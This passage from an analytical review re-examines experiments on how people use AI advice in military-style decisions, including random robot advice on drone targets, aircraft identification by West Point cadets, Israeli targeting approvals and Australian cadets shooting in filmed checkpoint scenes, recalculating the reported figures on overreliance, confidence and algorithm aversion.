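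In the first experiment, reversing the same share of answers indiscriminately would have left participants correct on 46 percent of the trials where the AI disagreed with them (0.721 − 0.442 × 0.583). They were correct on 53.8 percent because they had some idea of when they were wrong. If their first answers were as accurate on these trials as on the others, which is likely because the advice was random, they reversed about 53 percent of their correct answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones. This difference was far too small to make up for the correct answers they abandoned.

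The second experiment's figures are harder to reconcile. If people had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, about 45 percent would have been right afterward. Holbrook and colleagues again report that people were less likely to reverse a right answer, which should normally make the figure higher, yet they give 41.3 percent. The figures would be consistent if more than 75 percent of first answers on the disagreement trials had been right, but the overall figure was 65 percent, and a gap that large would be strange with over 400 participants and random advice. The data are public, so this could be checked. The first experiment's 54 percent is safer to cite.

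### Confidence from a coin toss

A robot that agrees at random is as likely to agree with a wrong answer as with a right one, so its agreement does not change the odds that the answer is right. Someone who had a 72 percent chance of being right before the robot agreed still has a 72 percent chance afterwards. Yet participants' confidence rose by 16 points in both experiments when the robot agreed, which is confidence inflation because their accuracy did not improve.

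In most studies it is harder to tell whether the confidence people gain from an adviser's agreement is unjustified, because agreement from a useful adviser is evidence that they are right. Van der Biest and colleagues also found that people were more confident when their decision matched the advice, but some of that extra confidence was justified because the advisers were right on every easy trial and on 78 percent of the hard ones. In the drone task, the advice was random, so none of the extra confidence was justified. Journalists have reported similar gains in civilian tasks. For example, Priyadarshini (2026) reported in *Study says relying on AI can turn doubt into false confidence* that wrong AI advice left people less accurate and more confident.

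The robot's disagreement did not cancel the confidence people gained when it agreed. When it disagreed, people who kept their answer lost 8 to 9 points of confidence, while those who switched to its answer felt about as sure as before, or slightly surer. Averaged over all disagreements, confidence fell by about 4 points in the first experiment and barely changed in the second. Over all trials, confidence rose by about 6 points in one experiment and 8 in the other, while accuracy fell.

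Some of that overall rise might have occurred without a robot, since no control group answered twice without advice. But the robot agreed or disagreed at random, so its responses caused the difference between the two kinds of trial. Average confidence changed by about 20 points more after agreement than after disagreement in the first experiment, and by 16 points more in the second.

The ratings do not show how well calibrated participants were, because it is unclear what probability each rating represents. Someone guessing between two options has a 50 percent chance of being right, but might reasonably mark 0 on a scale that begins at "not at all" confident. In the first experiment, the average initial rating was 55, and participants were right 72 percent of the time. If the rating is read as a probability, they were badly underconfident, and the robot's agreement raised their confidence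 to almost exactly match their accuracy. If 0 means a 50 percent chance and 100 means certainty, a rating of 55 means about 78 percent, so participants were already a little overconfident, and agreement raised their confidence to about 86 percent. Agreement inflates confidence on either reading, but on the first it happens to improve calibration.

Participants' calibration looks worse in a comparison that does not depend on the confidence scale. By the calculation above, people in the first experiment who kept their answer when the robot disagreed were right about 81 percent of the time, because they tended to hold firm when they had seen the symbol clearly. Their confidence ended at about 56. When the robot agreed, people were right about 72 percent of the time but their confidence ended at about 71, so they were more confident in the less accurate answers. Before the advice, they had been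 more confident in the answers they went on to defend, rating them 66, compared with an average of about 55 for all answers. Some of the drop from 66 may have happened without the advice, since unusually high ratings tend to fall when people repeat them. Even so, the random advice made confidence a worse guide to which answers to rely on.

### Was it unreasonable to listen?

Holbrook and colleagues call the behavior overtrust, and participants did trust the robot more than its random advice warranted. But this may not have been a mistake given what they knew, because nobody told them that the advice was random. The researchers introduced the robot as a partner offering an independent assessment. It described itself as programmed to process this kind of image, though fallible, and it agreed with the participant on the practice trial.

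Suppose a participant thought the robot was about as good at the task as they were, and that its errors were unrelated to theirs. Agreement would then raise their chance of being right from 72 to about 87 percent, and disagreement would lower it to 50 percent, making it equally sensible to keep or reverse their choice. In the first experiment, participants reversed 58 percent of the time when the robot disagreed. Participants in the second experiment rated ability at the task on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the robot 3.78 and themselves 2.85 on average. Anyone who already thought the robot was that much better had good reason to defer to it most of the time. But participants gave these ratings after the task, and some may have raised their opinion of the robot because they had followed its advice.

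By the standard of Hullman and colleagues, the experiments do not establish a bias, because participants lacked the information needed to find the best answer. They are not a clear case of automation bias either, because the symbol had vanished and participants had only their memory of seeing it for two thirds of a second. An operator who can go back to the radar track is better able to check the AI's advice.

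The same habit of reversing answers when the robot disagreed would have helped participants with a good adviser. If the robot had been right 90 percent of the time, independently of the participant, people would have been right in only 22 percent of the cases where it contradicted them. Reversing 58 percent of those answers would have raised their accuracy in these cases to about 55 percent, and reversing more would have raised it further. The experiments show how much accuracy people lose by deferring to random advice, but not whether people defer too much to machines in general or would have deferred less to a human partner, since no group had one.

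Six agreements in twelve trials told participants very little about whether the robot was useless, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred this from how often it disagreed with them. A robot as accurate as the participants, with independent errors, would agree with them on about 60 percent of trials, or seven out of twelve, and would agree on six or fewer about one time in three. Even a robot that was right 90 percent of the time would agree on six or fewer about one time in six.

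Feedback would probably have changed the result. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, ran nine experiments in which 360 people got to know two computerized advisers and then chose between them. When people learned the right answers, they overwhelmingly preferred an accurate adviser to an agreeable one. Without feedback, they could still tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones to some extent, but they also favored advisers who agreed with them. Agreement is a fair sign of accuracy if both parties judge independently and do better than chance. The drone robot's advice was independent of participants' judgments, but participants could not see that it was no better than chance.

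Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, explored how people can learn about an adviser without feedback by using their own confidence as the test. People trust an adviser less when it contradicts them on something they are sure about. This works poorly in a task designed to keep people unsure, so the lack of feedback limits the drone result. The result is still relevant because operators may have to act before anyone knows the truth, which may stay unknown even after a strike. But a trained operator should at least have seen the system's record on cases where the answer was known.

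### Students, volunteers and soldiers

The participants had no relevant training, though it is not clear that training would have helped them remember a checkmark. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble military target identification, and they call for tests on soldiers, police and emergency medical staff. Soldiers might have a different attitude to the machine. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) drew attention to a study in which they tended to discount AI advice. The kind of question matters too, since people may readily believe that a machine has seen a symbol they missed but still reject its moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical dilemmas in military decisions, none of the participants with a robot adviser described following it blindly in their written reasons, and several doubted that a computer could understand morality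 at all.

The reversal rates of 58 and 67 percent are poor predictions for a military unit because they depend on a hard memory task, a stranger's description of the robot, and participants with little reason to trust their own judgment. The effect of agreement on confidence looks more robust. It was almost the same size in students in a laboratory and older adults at home, and a unit that rarely reversed its decisions could still show it, since it required no change of mind. The experiments did not test whether soldiers' confidence responds as strongly.

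Holbrook and colleagues mention a common proposal for reducing overreliance, which is to give people time to think before they see the advice. Their own participants already had some of this protection, since they had unlimited time for their first answer and committed to it and rated it before the robot spoke. When the robot disagreed, they still changed their answer more than half the time. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who judged first were more skeptical of advice that contradicted them, and they felt more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they followed it. Answering first may help people who have good grounds for their answer, which the drone task was designed not to provide.

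### Following a robot through a fire

Holbrook's laboratory has since moved to studying simulated emergencies in virtual reality, with smoke, heat and the smell of burning. According to UC Merced's *How I AI*, more than half of the participants in one study delayed leaving a building because a robot told them to stay. People were also significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots than mechanical-looking ones, so appearance had a clearer effect than in the drone task. These studies address the complaint that the earlier simulation was not stressful, but whether people followed a robot does not show how confident they were that they were going the right way.

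Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026) describes the latest of these experiments, in which nearly three in five people followed a robot into mortal danger after watching it lose its way and admit mistakes. In Burga's experiment, a single failure seemed to remove most of the AI's influence. The robot's admissions may partly explain the difference, since Burga's AI did not acknowledge its error. Holbrook and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people trusted a robot more when it made an obvious error and reacted with humanlike emotion than when it made no error.

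## Aircraft identification with AI advice described as tested or untested

In Burga's experiment and the drone experiments, the advice came only from a machine, and the researchers did not vary what they told participants about how much it had been tested. Two studies of aircraft identification varied both the source of the advice and how that source was described. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed just over 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. Both studies recorded whether people changed their answers after receiving advice, but neither asked how confident people were in those answers.

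Mistakes in identifying aircraft killed three people in two accidents in 2003 cited by Horowitz and Kahn. Failures in a Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to both.

### The task

Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with a clear view and no time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had either ten or seven seconds to identify each of ten test aircraft, all partly hidden. They could still see enough to work out the answer in the five easier trials, but one of the three features was completely hidden in the five harder ones.

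After each answer, a teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, offered its own identification. Participants read that the teammate had either "undergone extensive testing and training" for such conditions or was still going through this process. They saw a reminder of their first answer and then kept or changed it. In about one in nine trials, participants instead read that the team was out of reach, and their first answer stood.

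The researchers randomized whether the advice was right, separately from its source and description, so the "tested" sources were no more accurate than the "untested" ones. Both were right about half the time. As in the drone experiments, participants did not know this.

Both papers call the tested sources "high confidence" and the untested ones "low confidence". These labels are unfortunate because they refer to a description of the source's reliability, not to a probability that the AI states for a particular aircraft or to the participant's own confidence. Horowitz and Kahn's "self-confidence" measure is the number of practice aircraft a person identified correctly. It measures accuracy, although people knew their practice results and may have felt more or less sure because of them.

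### The curve for AI background

Horowitz and Kahn expected people's use of AI advice to follow a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. Someone with no background in AI would distrust it, someone with a little would rely on it too much, and someone with a lot would rely on it about the right amount. They combined each person's scores for AI familiarity, experience and knowledge into an index from 0 to 1.

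With other characteristics held at their averages, the predicted chance of switching after AI advice rose from 20 percent at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25 percent, then fell to 16 percent at the top. The published coefficients give that 16 percent at an index value of 1, but no participant scored above 0.9. At 0.9, the same coefficients give about 19 percent, which is almost the rate for people with no background. High scores were also rare, and only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both AI knowledge questions right.

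If a switching rate of 20 percent shows that novices are averse to AI, then a rate of 16 or 19 percent can't show that experts rely on it appropriately. The rate alone can't distinguish aversion from appropriate reliance, because it doesn't measure whether people switched when they should have.

An appendix to the paper reports how often people who did badly in practice corrected a mistake by switching to the AI's answer, and how often they created one. Corrections rose from around 50 percent of these switches among those with little AI background to nearly 70 percent among those with the most. Since the advice was random, a person who guessed at first and then switched indiscriminately would correct a mistake in 50 percent of switches, so the people with more background had some sense of when to follow the advice. They may have learned this from their experience with AI, or they may just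 have been paying more attention to the aircraft.

Describing the adviser as extensively tested had a small effect. It raised switching by 1.7 percentage points for an AI and 1.6 points for a human analyst, compared with an average switching rate of 23 percent. Making the aircraft harder to see raised switching after AI advice by about twice as much. The description had more effect on people who were good at the task. Those with a perfect practice score switched about 20 percent of the time for a tested AI and 16 percent for an untested one, while those with low scores switched at similar rates for both.

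### West Point

Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets enrolled in a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part in return for a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the course's points. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers right | 52% | 77% |
| Switched, in the paper's summary tables | 23% | 14% |
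| Switched, in the paper's text | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Switched with a tested source (text) | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Switched with an untested source (text) | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Switched from right to wrong on AI advice, share of easier AI trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, predicted for trials with wrong AI advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| "Algorithm aversion", share of easier AI trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the source was described as tested as when it was described as untested, while young, university-educated members of the public switched about equally often in both cases. If every trial is treated as independent, the 95 percent interval is about 2 to 6 points for the cadets' difference of 3.9 points, and about −1 to 2 points for the public's difference of 0.3 points. These intervals are a little too narrow because each person contributed up to ten trials, but the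 cadets probably did respond more strongly. The public's interval includes the 1.7 points that Horowitz and Kahn found for AI advice in the full sample, so young people with a university education may respond to the description as weakly as everyone else does, rather than not at all.

Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Cadets switched in 6.5 percent of trials with an AI and 6.1 percent with an analyst. The public switched in 12.1 percent with an AI and 11.1 percent with an analyst. Neither difference was statistically significant. Burga's experiment lacked this comparison. The result suggests that much of what researchers call automation bias may be a response to advice in general, at least for a task as simple as recognizing an aircraft. People might still respond differently to an AI than to a person when the advice is to launch a nuclear strike.

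### Two sets of switching rates

Kahn and colleagues report two switching rates for each group and do not explain why the rates in the text are about half of those in the summary tables. The difference is too large to come only from the text counting the trials without advice, in which nobody could switch. Those trials are about a ninth of the total, so including them would lower the public's rate from 23 to about 20 percent and the cadets' from 14 to about 12.

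A factor of two might arise if the percentages in the text included only switches after wrong advice, or only switches after right advice, but were calculated over all trials. If the cadets' 8.5 and 4.6 percent include only switches after wrong advice, cadets made more mistakes when they believed the source was tested, but if they include only switches after right advice, cadets did better when they believed this.

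The table's 23 percent is the safer figure for how often the public switched overall, because it matches the rate in the nine-country study. Cadets switched less than the public by a similar proportion in both sets of figures, so that comparison holds whichever set is right. The size of the effect of describing the AI advice as tested or untested may depend on which set is right.

### From the right answer to the wrong one

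Switching is harmful when someone abandons a correct identification because of incorrect advice. Kahn and colleagues counted these cases in the easier trials with AI advice, where participants could in principle have checked the answer. Their measure is therefore closer to automation bias in the strict sense than any measure in the drone experiments, where the evidence had disappeared from the screen. Cadets switched this way in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 percent) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent).

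Those denominators are too large. The text describes selecting trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets had five easier trials each, or 1,180 in all, and an AI gave the advice in about 44 percent of trials, which makes roughly 520. The 516 must therefore be almost every easier trial with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right or agreed with the cadet. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580.

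A regression in the same paper uses only the trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and repeated answers from the same person. It predicts harmful switches in 8.3 percent of these trials for cadets (95 percent interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). These rates are about double the raw ones, as expected if the AI was wrong half the time. The odds of a harmful switch were about 60 percent lower for cadets, though the interval runs from 19 to 81 percent.

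Even 8.3 percent understates how often people abandoned correct answers, because the denominator includes people whose first answer was wrong. If first answers in the easier trials were as accurate as during practice, the public gave up about 35 percent of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them, and the cadets about 10 percent. The cadets' advantage is not due to the choice of denominator, and a better one would probably make it larger. But that advantage is based on only 20 harmful switches by cadets, compared with 46 expected at the public's rate, and the average cadet saw an easier aircraft with wrong AI advice about once.

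### Why 45 percent is not a rate of rejection

Kahn and colleagues report that participants showed algorithm aversion in about 45 percent of trials, with no real difference between cadets and the public. They conclude that people were far more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice, and that whatever protected cadets from automation bias did not reduce their algorithm aversion. Neither conclusion follows if the 45 percent includes trials in which people kept an answer that the AI agreed with, and the arithmetic indicates that it does.

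In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin describe research on overreliance as being about people who accept a wrong recommendation or override a right one. People can't override a recommendation that matches their own answer, so when there are two possible answers, a person rejects correct advice only by keeping a wrong first answer.

The AI was right in about half of the 516 trials. For cadets to have rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of all trials, they would have had to start with the wrong answer in about 89 percent of the trials in which the AI was right. People who guess are wrong only 50 percent of the time, and cadets were wrong on only 23 percent of the practice aircraft. At that error rate, cadets who rejected every correction would have rejected correct advice in at most about 12 percent of all trials. For the public, who were wrong on 48 percent of the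 practice aircraft, the maximum would be about 24 percent.

The number makes sense if "aversion" means that the AI was right and the participant did not switch. The paper's definition, "the failure to follow correct algorithmic advice", allows this reading. Under it, a cadet who identified every aircraft correctly, and so had no reason to switch, would show algorithm aversion in half of all trials. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer for reasons other than distrust, such as confidence in it. In most of these trials, participants probably kept their answer because the AI had agreed with it.

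This also explains why the two groups look so similar. If the figure is the half of trials with correct advice minus the few in which people switched, any group that rarely switches will score a little under 50 percent, however its members treat advice that contradicts them. The cadets may have been less averse than the public, as Kahn and colleagues had predicted, or more averse.

The published counts are too coarse to show how often people kept a wrong first answer when the AI was right. If half of the cadets' 516 trials had correct advice, they switched in about 29 of those 258. But the advice was random, so the number of trials with correct advice could easily have been 236 or 280, which would put the switches anywhere from 7 to 51. With perhaps 60 wrong first answers to correct, the cadets could have ignored nearly every useful correction or accepted most of them. Anyone with the trial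 data could calculate the rate directly.

Kahn and colleagues give a historical example of algorithm aversion that does involve a disagreement. By their account, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected its output and shot the aircraft down. Evidence on whether soldiers today reject useful advice has to come from other experiments, such as the one with Israeli personnel that Schneier highlighted.

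### Is the cadets' trust better calibrated?

Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' results as better calibrated trust and connect them to West Point's aim of teaching cadets to match their expectations of an AI system to its real accuracy. In this experiment, however, tested and untested sources were both accurate about 50 percent of the time, so cadets who gave more weight to the tested ones were responding to a difference in accuracy that did not exist.

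The cadets had no way to know that, and preferring the tested source was sensible. But being told that a system had undergone "extensive testing" did not tell them how well it had performed, and a system can do badly in extensive tests. As in the drone task, participants lacked the numbers that would make one response correct, so the experiment can show that cadets responded in the right direction but not that their trust was calibrated.

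It also can't show how well calibrated the cadets' own judgments were, because nobody asked them how sure they were. If the AI's agreement made cadets more confident, as the robot's did in the drone experiments, none of these measures would have detected it.

Cadets may have switched less because they were better at identifying aircraft, which is a simpler explanation than well-calibrated trust. If the adviser's errors are independent of the cadet's, a cadet who is right 77 percent of the time should switch only if they believe the adviser is right more often. Members of the public were right 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance, even with a clear view and no time limit, so they should have deferred to almost any adviser they thought competent.

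Random advice disagrees with people half the time, so a switching rate of 23 percent means that participants changed their answers in at most 46 percent of disagreements. Given what they knew, they may have relied on the advice too little. Yet the paper counts following advice that happened to be wrong as automation bias, even for people who, like Burga's novices, could make little use of the evidence on the screen.

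Skill might also explain the cadets' response to the description. In the nine-country study, people with perfect practice scores switched about four points more for a tested AI than for an untested one, much like the cadets, though most of them had presumably never attended a military academy. The cadets' advantage on harmful switches remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores. But five practice aircraft measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment removes only part of skill's influence.

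### Training, effort and the year 2022

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presented the study as evidence that such training works. But cadets were not randomly assigned to training, and Kahn and colleagues write that they cannot definitively prove its effect. Defense One also reported that cadets were more likely to check "the tool's own confidence indicators", but the AI in this experiment displayed none, and cadets had only the sentence about its testing.

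West Point cadets differ from the comparison group in many ways besides their training. The academy selected them, and they expect to use such systems in their careers. They were 72 percent male, compared with 43 percent of the comparison group, and 59 percent had a technical education, compared with 36 percent. The comparison group also came from nine countries, and the regression does not adjust for country. Students at American civilian universities would have been a closer match.

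The cadets may also have put in more effort than the public. They answered at the request of their course director, while the public took part in an online survey and scored close to chance in practice. Someone who clicks at random would switch from a right answer to a wrong one in 25 percent of trials with wrong advice, which is more than the public's 18 percent. Careless answers, rather than too much trust in the AI, could therefore explain part of the gap. No group answered twice without advice, but the data should show how often people abandoned an answer that the adviser had just confirmed, which could serve as a substitute measure of careless switching.

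The public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of November that year. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because recognizing an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, and because the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed much. The first reason is a good one for comparing accuracy on the aircraft, but it does not address how people judge advice from an AI. Kahn and colleagues themselves attribute some of the cadets' higher scores for AI background to the tools that had appeared since 2022. The comparison cannot separate the effects of a West Point education from those of three years of public exposure to chatbots.

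In the regression, neither AI background nor general attitudes to AI predicted harmful switches. The cadets' advantage must therefore come largely from something other than education about AI, or from learning that the AI background index does not capture. The index uses two quiz questions and a list of familiar applications, which may be a poor measure of what a military academy teaches about weighing a source.

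In a later civilian experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (2025), attitudes did predict performance, and did so better than demographic factors. The 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had extracted from company reports, and those who were skeptical of AI caught its errors more reliably. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned the other way. This doubt about accuracy could have protected the cadets without showing up in the regression, because they were keener on AI in other respects and their overall attitude score was almost the same as the public's.

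Horowitz was more cautious about the training than the headline, telling Defense One that the results suggest it "could be effective" and that cadets are probably not representative of the military as a whole. West Point could test the effect of training directly by giving some cadets its AI instruction a term before the others and running the aircraft task in between. Asking cadets to rate their confidence from 50 to 100 percent after each answer would add a few seconds per trial and show whether the instruction changed how sure they were as well as how often they switched answers.

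## Targeting experiments in which soldiers discounted AI

The West Point study could not show whether soldiers reject good advice from an AI. In a second study, 2,015 Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from an AI. In a third, 81 Australian officer cadets decided whether to shoot people in filmed scenes, and AI labels on the screen made no detectable difference. Both findings are hard to reconcile with press reports that Israeli officers approved AI-generated targets in Gaza after about 20 seconds each. But the experiments and the reports concern different things, and only the Australian experiment had known right answers.

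### Who supplied the intelligence

The Israeli study that Schneier highlighted is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a close replica of an AI decision aid used in military targeting and ran two experiments with it. According to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, personnel in a simulated decision assessed intelligence about a target that came from either an AI or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to the AI because it seemed objective, or prefer human analysts because of doubts about the AI's limits and about who would answer for a mistake.

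Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers rather than from AI, especially when the expected collateral damage was high, according to *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026). Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference. A reader who commented on Schneier's post describes this information as three points of source data shown with each scenario in the second experiment. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* calls it "explainable AI" and says it led people to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully.

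Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary gives approval rates, which matter because a difference of five percentage points could be statistically significant in a sample of 2,000. If personnel approved 90 percent of the strikes based on human intelligence and 85 percent of those based on AI, they would be averse to AI relative to humans but would still approve most of the AI-based strikes.

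The link with collateral damage looks like growing distrust of AI as the stakes rise, but it could also arise if trust stayed the same. Suppose that striking a genuine target is worth B, that striking the wrong person does harm M, and that the strike does harm C to civilians nearby in either case. Approving it is then worthwhile only if the probability p that the target is genuine is high enough:

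p > (M + C) / (B + M)

If B and M are both 10, the threshold is 80 percent when C is 6 and 90 percent when C is 8. An officer who thinks that AI identifications are right 88 percent of the time and human ones 94 percent would approve both at the lower level of civilian harm, but only the human one at the higher level. The officer trusts the AI no less at the higher level, but the small difference in trust between the two sources now affects the decision.

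The result may not be algorithm aversion in the strict sense, which requires the AI to be at least as good as the alternative. An officer may reasonably assume that a human analyst has checked a report against other sources and that an AI has not. When the evidence is hidden, who produced the report is one of the few clues to its quality. Officers need that clue less once they can see the evidence, which would explain why the gap disappeared. If so, the personnel were making sensible use of limited information. A general dislike of machines would more likely have persisted despite the extra detail, though a single experiment probably cannot rule it out.

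### Why fewer approvals are not better judgments

Whether to approve a strike depends on values as well as evidence, so the decision in a simulation has no right answer unless the experimenters specify whether the target is genuine and how much civilian harm is acceptable. The comment on Schneier's post also says that higher approval in the paper's tables was associated with being male, holding conservative views, and feeling vengeful toward the adversary, although vengefulness is not evidence of whether the target is a fighter.

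Even if the correct answers were known, a lower approval rate would not by itself show better judgment. Suppose an AI proposes 100 targets, of which 90 are genuine. One officer approves them all. Another distrusts the AI and rejects 40 at random, leaving 54 genuine targets and 6 mistaken ones. The second officer orders four fewer mistaken strikes, which may matter more than anything else about the decision, but each approved target is still only 90 percent likely to be genuine. If both officers are 99 percent sure of every target they approve, they are equally overconfident. To do better, the second officer would have to reject mistaken targets more often than genuine ones, or state a lower confidence.

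Shereshevsky reports that the study found no evidence of automation bias. The comparison supports only the narrower conclusion that personnel did not defer to the AI more than to human analysts. They might have deferred too much to both. A direct test for automation bias would need to include some wrong recommendations, show evidence of the errors on the screen, and count how often people approved those recommendations anyway.

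The researchers may also have measured participants' confidence in their decisions, since the same comment connects "decision certainty" with technological literacy. But the abstract and Shereshevsky's summary give no result for certainty, so it is unclear whether AI intelligence made personnel more or less sure of their decisions. The connection with technological literacy would not answer this, because it concerns only which people felt surer.

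### Labels on a gunner's screen

The Australian experiment did have right answers, and participants reported their confidence after every decision. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues studied vision AI, software that draws a box around an object on a screen and names it. Cadets from the Australian Defence Force Academy played a gunner operating a remote weapon 500 metres from a checkpoint and protecting colleagues on foot. They watched clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared and eventually produced a rifle, a gun, a camera or a phone. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. They either clicked the mouse to shoot or let the clip run out.

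Each cadet saw 12 clips. Some had correct labels imitating those of a commercial system called Athena AI, some had incorrect labels, and some had none. In August 2024, 54 cadets watched clear footage. The researchers found no effect of the labels on their decisions and suspected that the weapons had been too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 cadets in September.

| Label | Right decisions, clear clips | Right decisions, blurred clips |
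|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| All clips | 77.6% | 69.4% |

The rates for each label must cover all clips, although Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues present them as covering only the checkpoint scenes with a rifle or a camera. The rates average out to the accuracy for all clips, whereas those scenes had an error rate of 39 percent in the clear round.

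On the blurred clips, cadets did slightly better with incorrect labels than with correct ones, which is hard to explain except as chance. None of the label effects was statistically significant in the researchers' regressions.

### Who the cadets shot

Most of the mistakes went in one direction, but the published interpretation reverses that direction. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report that cadets in the clear round were right 96.1 percent of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9 percent when they should have shot, and conclude that cadets hesitated to shoot. If about half of the clips showed a weapon, as the design implies, those rates would give an overall accuracy of about 82.5 percent, not 77.6.

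The numbers do fit if they describe the cadets' own choices, with 96.1 percent of decisions to hold fire and 68.9 percent of decisions to shoot being correct. In that case, cadets fired in about two thirds of the clear clips. They failed to shoot about 3 percent of the armed people and shot about 41 percent of those holding a camera or a phone. By the same calculation, in the blurred round they failed to shoot about 8 percent of the armed people and shot about 52 percent of the others.

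The regression shows the same pattern. For a person in military clothing with an incorrect label, it predicts that 94 percent of decisions would be correct if the person held a rifle and 32 percent if they held a camera. With blurred footage, the figure for the camera falls to 20 percent. Most cadets shot the person with the camera. The researchers chose a camera with an unusual shape because soldiers do encounter unfamiliar objects, and they think its shape explains the mistakes.

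Cadets therefore made many errors that a good AI decision aid could have corrected, nearly all of them in the camera scenes. The regression estimates one label effect for rifles and cameras together. Cadets already judged the rifle scenes correctly more than nine times in ten, so correct labels could hardly improve those decisions, and averaging over both devices would dilute any benefit the labels had for the camera. Comparing the three kinds of label in the camera clips alone would be a better test, although it would leave only about 54 decisions on clear clips and 27 on blurred ones for each kind.

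### What 81 cadets can rule out

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues call for more research but also suggest that vision AI may have "no effect to speak of" in situations like these. A result that is not statistically significant does not establish that the effect is negligible. Across both rounds, cadets were right about 76 percent of the time with correct labels and 75 percent with incorrect ones. If every decision is treated as independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −6 to 8 percentage points. For the blurred clips alone, where labels should matter most, it runs from −15 to 9.

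The experiment therefore makes a very large average effect unlikely, but it could easily have missed an effect of five percentage points. The researchers had about 324 decisions with each kind of label and would have needed more than a thousand to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that size. Their model's estimates are also noisy. For a person with a rifle and military clothing in the blurred footage, the model predicts 87 percent correct decisions with an incorrect label and 70 percent with no label. Chance could have produced a gap that large, so it is not good evidence that incorrect labels help gunners.

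If the labels really had no effect, that may have been because the cadets sensibly ignored them. There were as many incorrect labels as correct ones, so a "weapon" label was no evidence of a weapon, and ignoring the labels was the best policy. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the briefing had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and that this may have led some to disregard them entirely.

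Many cadets said afterwards that they stopped trusting the AI once they noticed its first mistake. A cadet who saw four correct and four incorrect labels in random order had a 93 percent chance of seeing an incorrect one within the first three. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest making the labels right 80 percent of the time in future experiments, which would show whether cadets can use labels that are usually right.

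Dobos and colleagues also think that people may feel more comfortable relying on what they see themselves. The cadets could watch the scene for as long as the clip lasted, and some found the clips too slow to feel urgent. The participants in the drone experiments had only a brief memory of what they saw, and they reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. The difference in results could easily come from what people could see, and need not mean that cadets are more skeptical of AI than civilians.

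### Sure of a wrong decision

After each clip, cadets answered "disagree", "neither agree nor disagree" or "agree" to the statement "I feel I made the right decision to either shoot or withhold fire". They agreed more often when they had been right, but Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe confidence as "overwhelmingly high" even after wrong decisions. By the calculation above, about nine in ten of the wrong decisions were shots at someone holding a camera or a phone. A cadet who mistook a camera for a weapon had no reason to doubt the shot, and nothing in the clip revealed the mistake afterwards.

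This looks like overconfidence, but three answer options cannot measure calibration. AI does not seem to have inflated confidence, which was high with correct labels, incorrect labels and no labels.

Confidence was also higher in the blurred round than in the clear one, although accuracy was eight points lower. Well-calibrated people would be less confident when they were less accurate, but the two rounds involved different cadets. A third of those in the blurred round said they had experience with similar scenes, compared with 11 percent in the clear round. That experience may have made them more confident without helping them recognize an odd-looking camera.

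The published breakdown could also have missed an effect of the labels on confidence. In the drone experiments, confidence rose when the robot agreed with people, whether or not they were right. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues instead group the confidence answers by whether the label was correct. A correct label contradicts a cadet who mistakes a camera for a weapon. Each group therefore mixes labels that supported the cadet's view with labels that contradicted it, and any rise and fall in confidence could cancel out. So many cadets already chose "agree" that the scale also left little room to show a rise.

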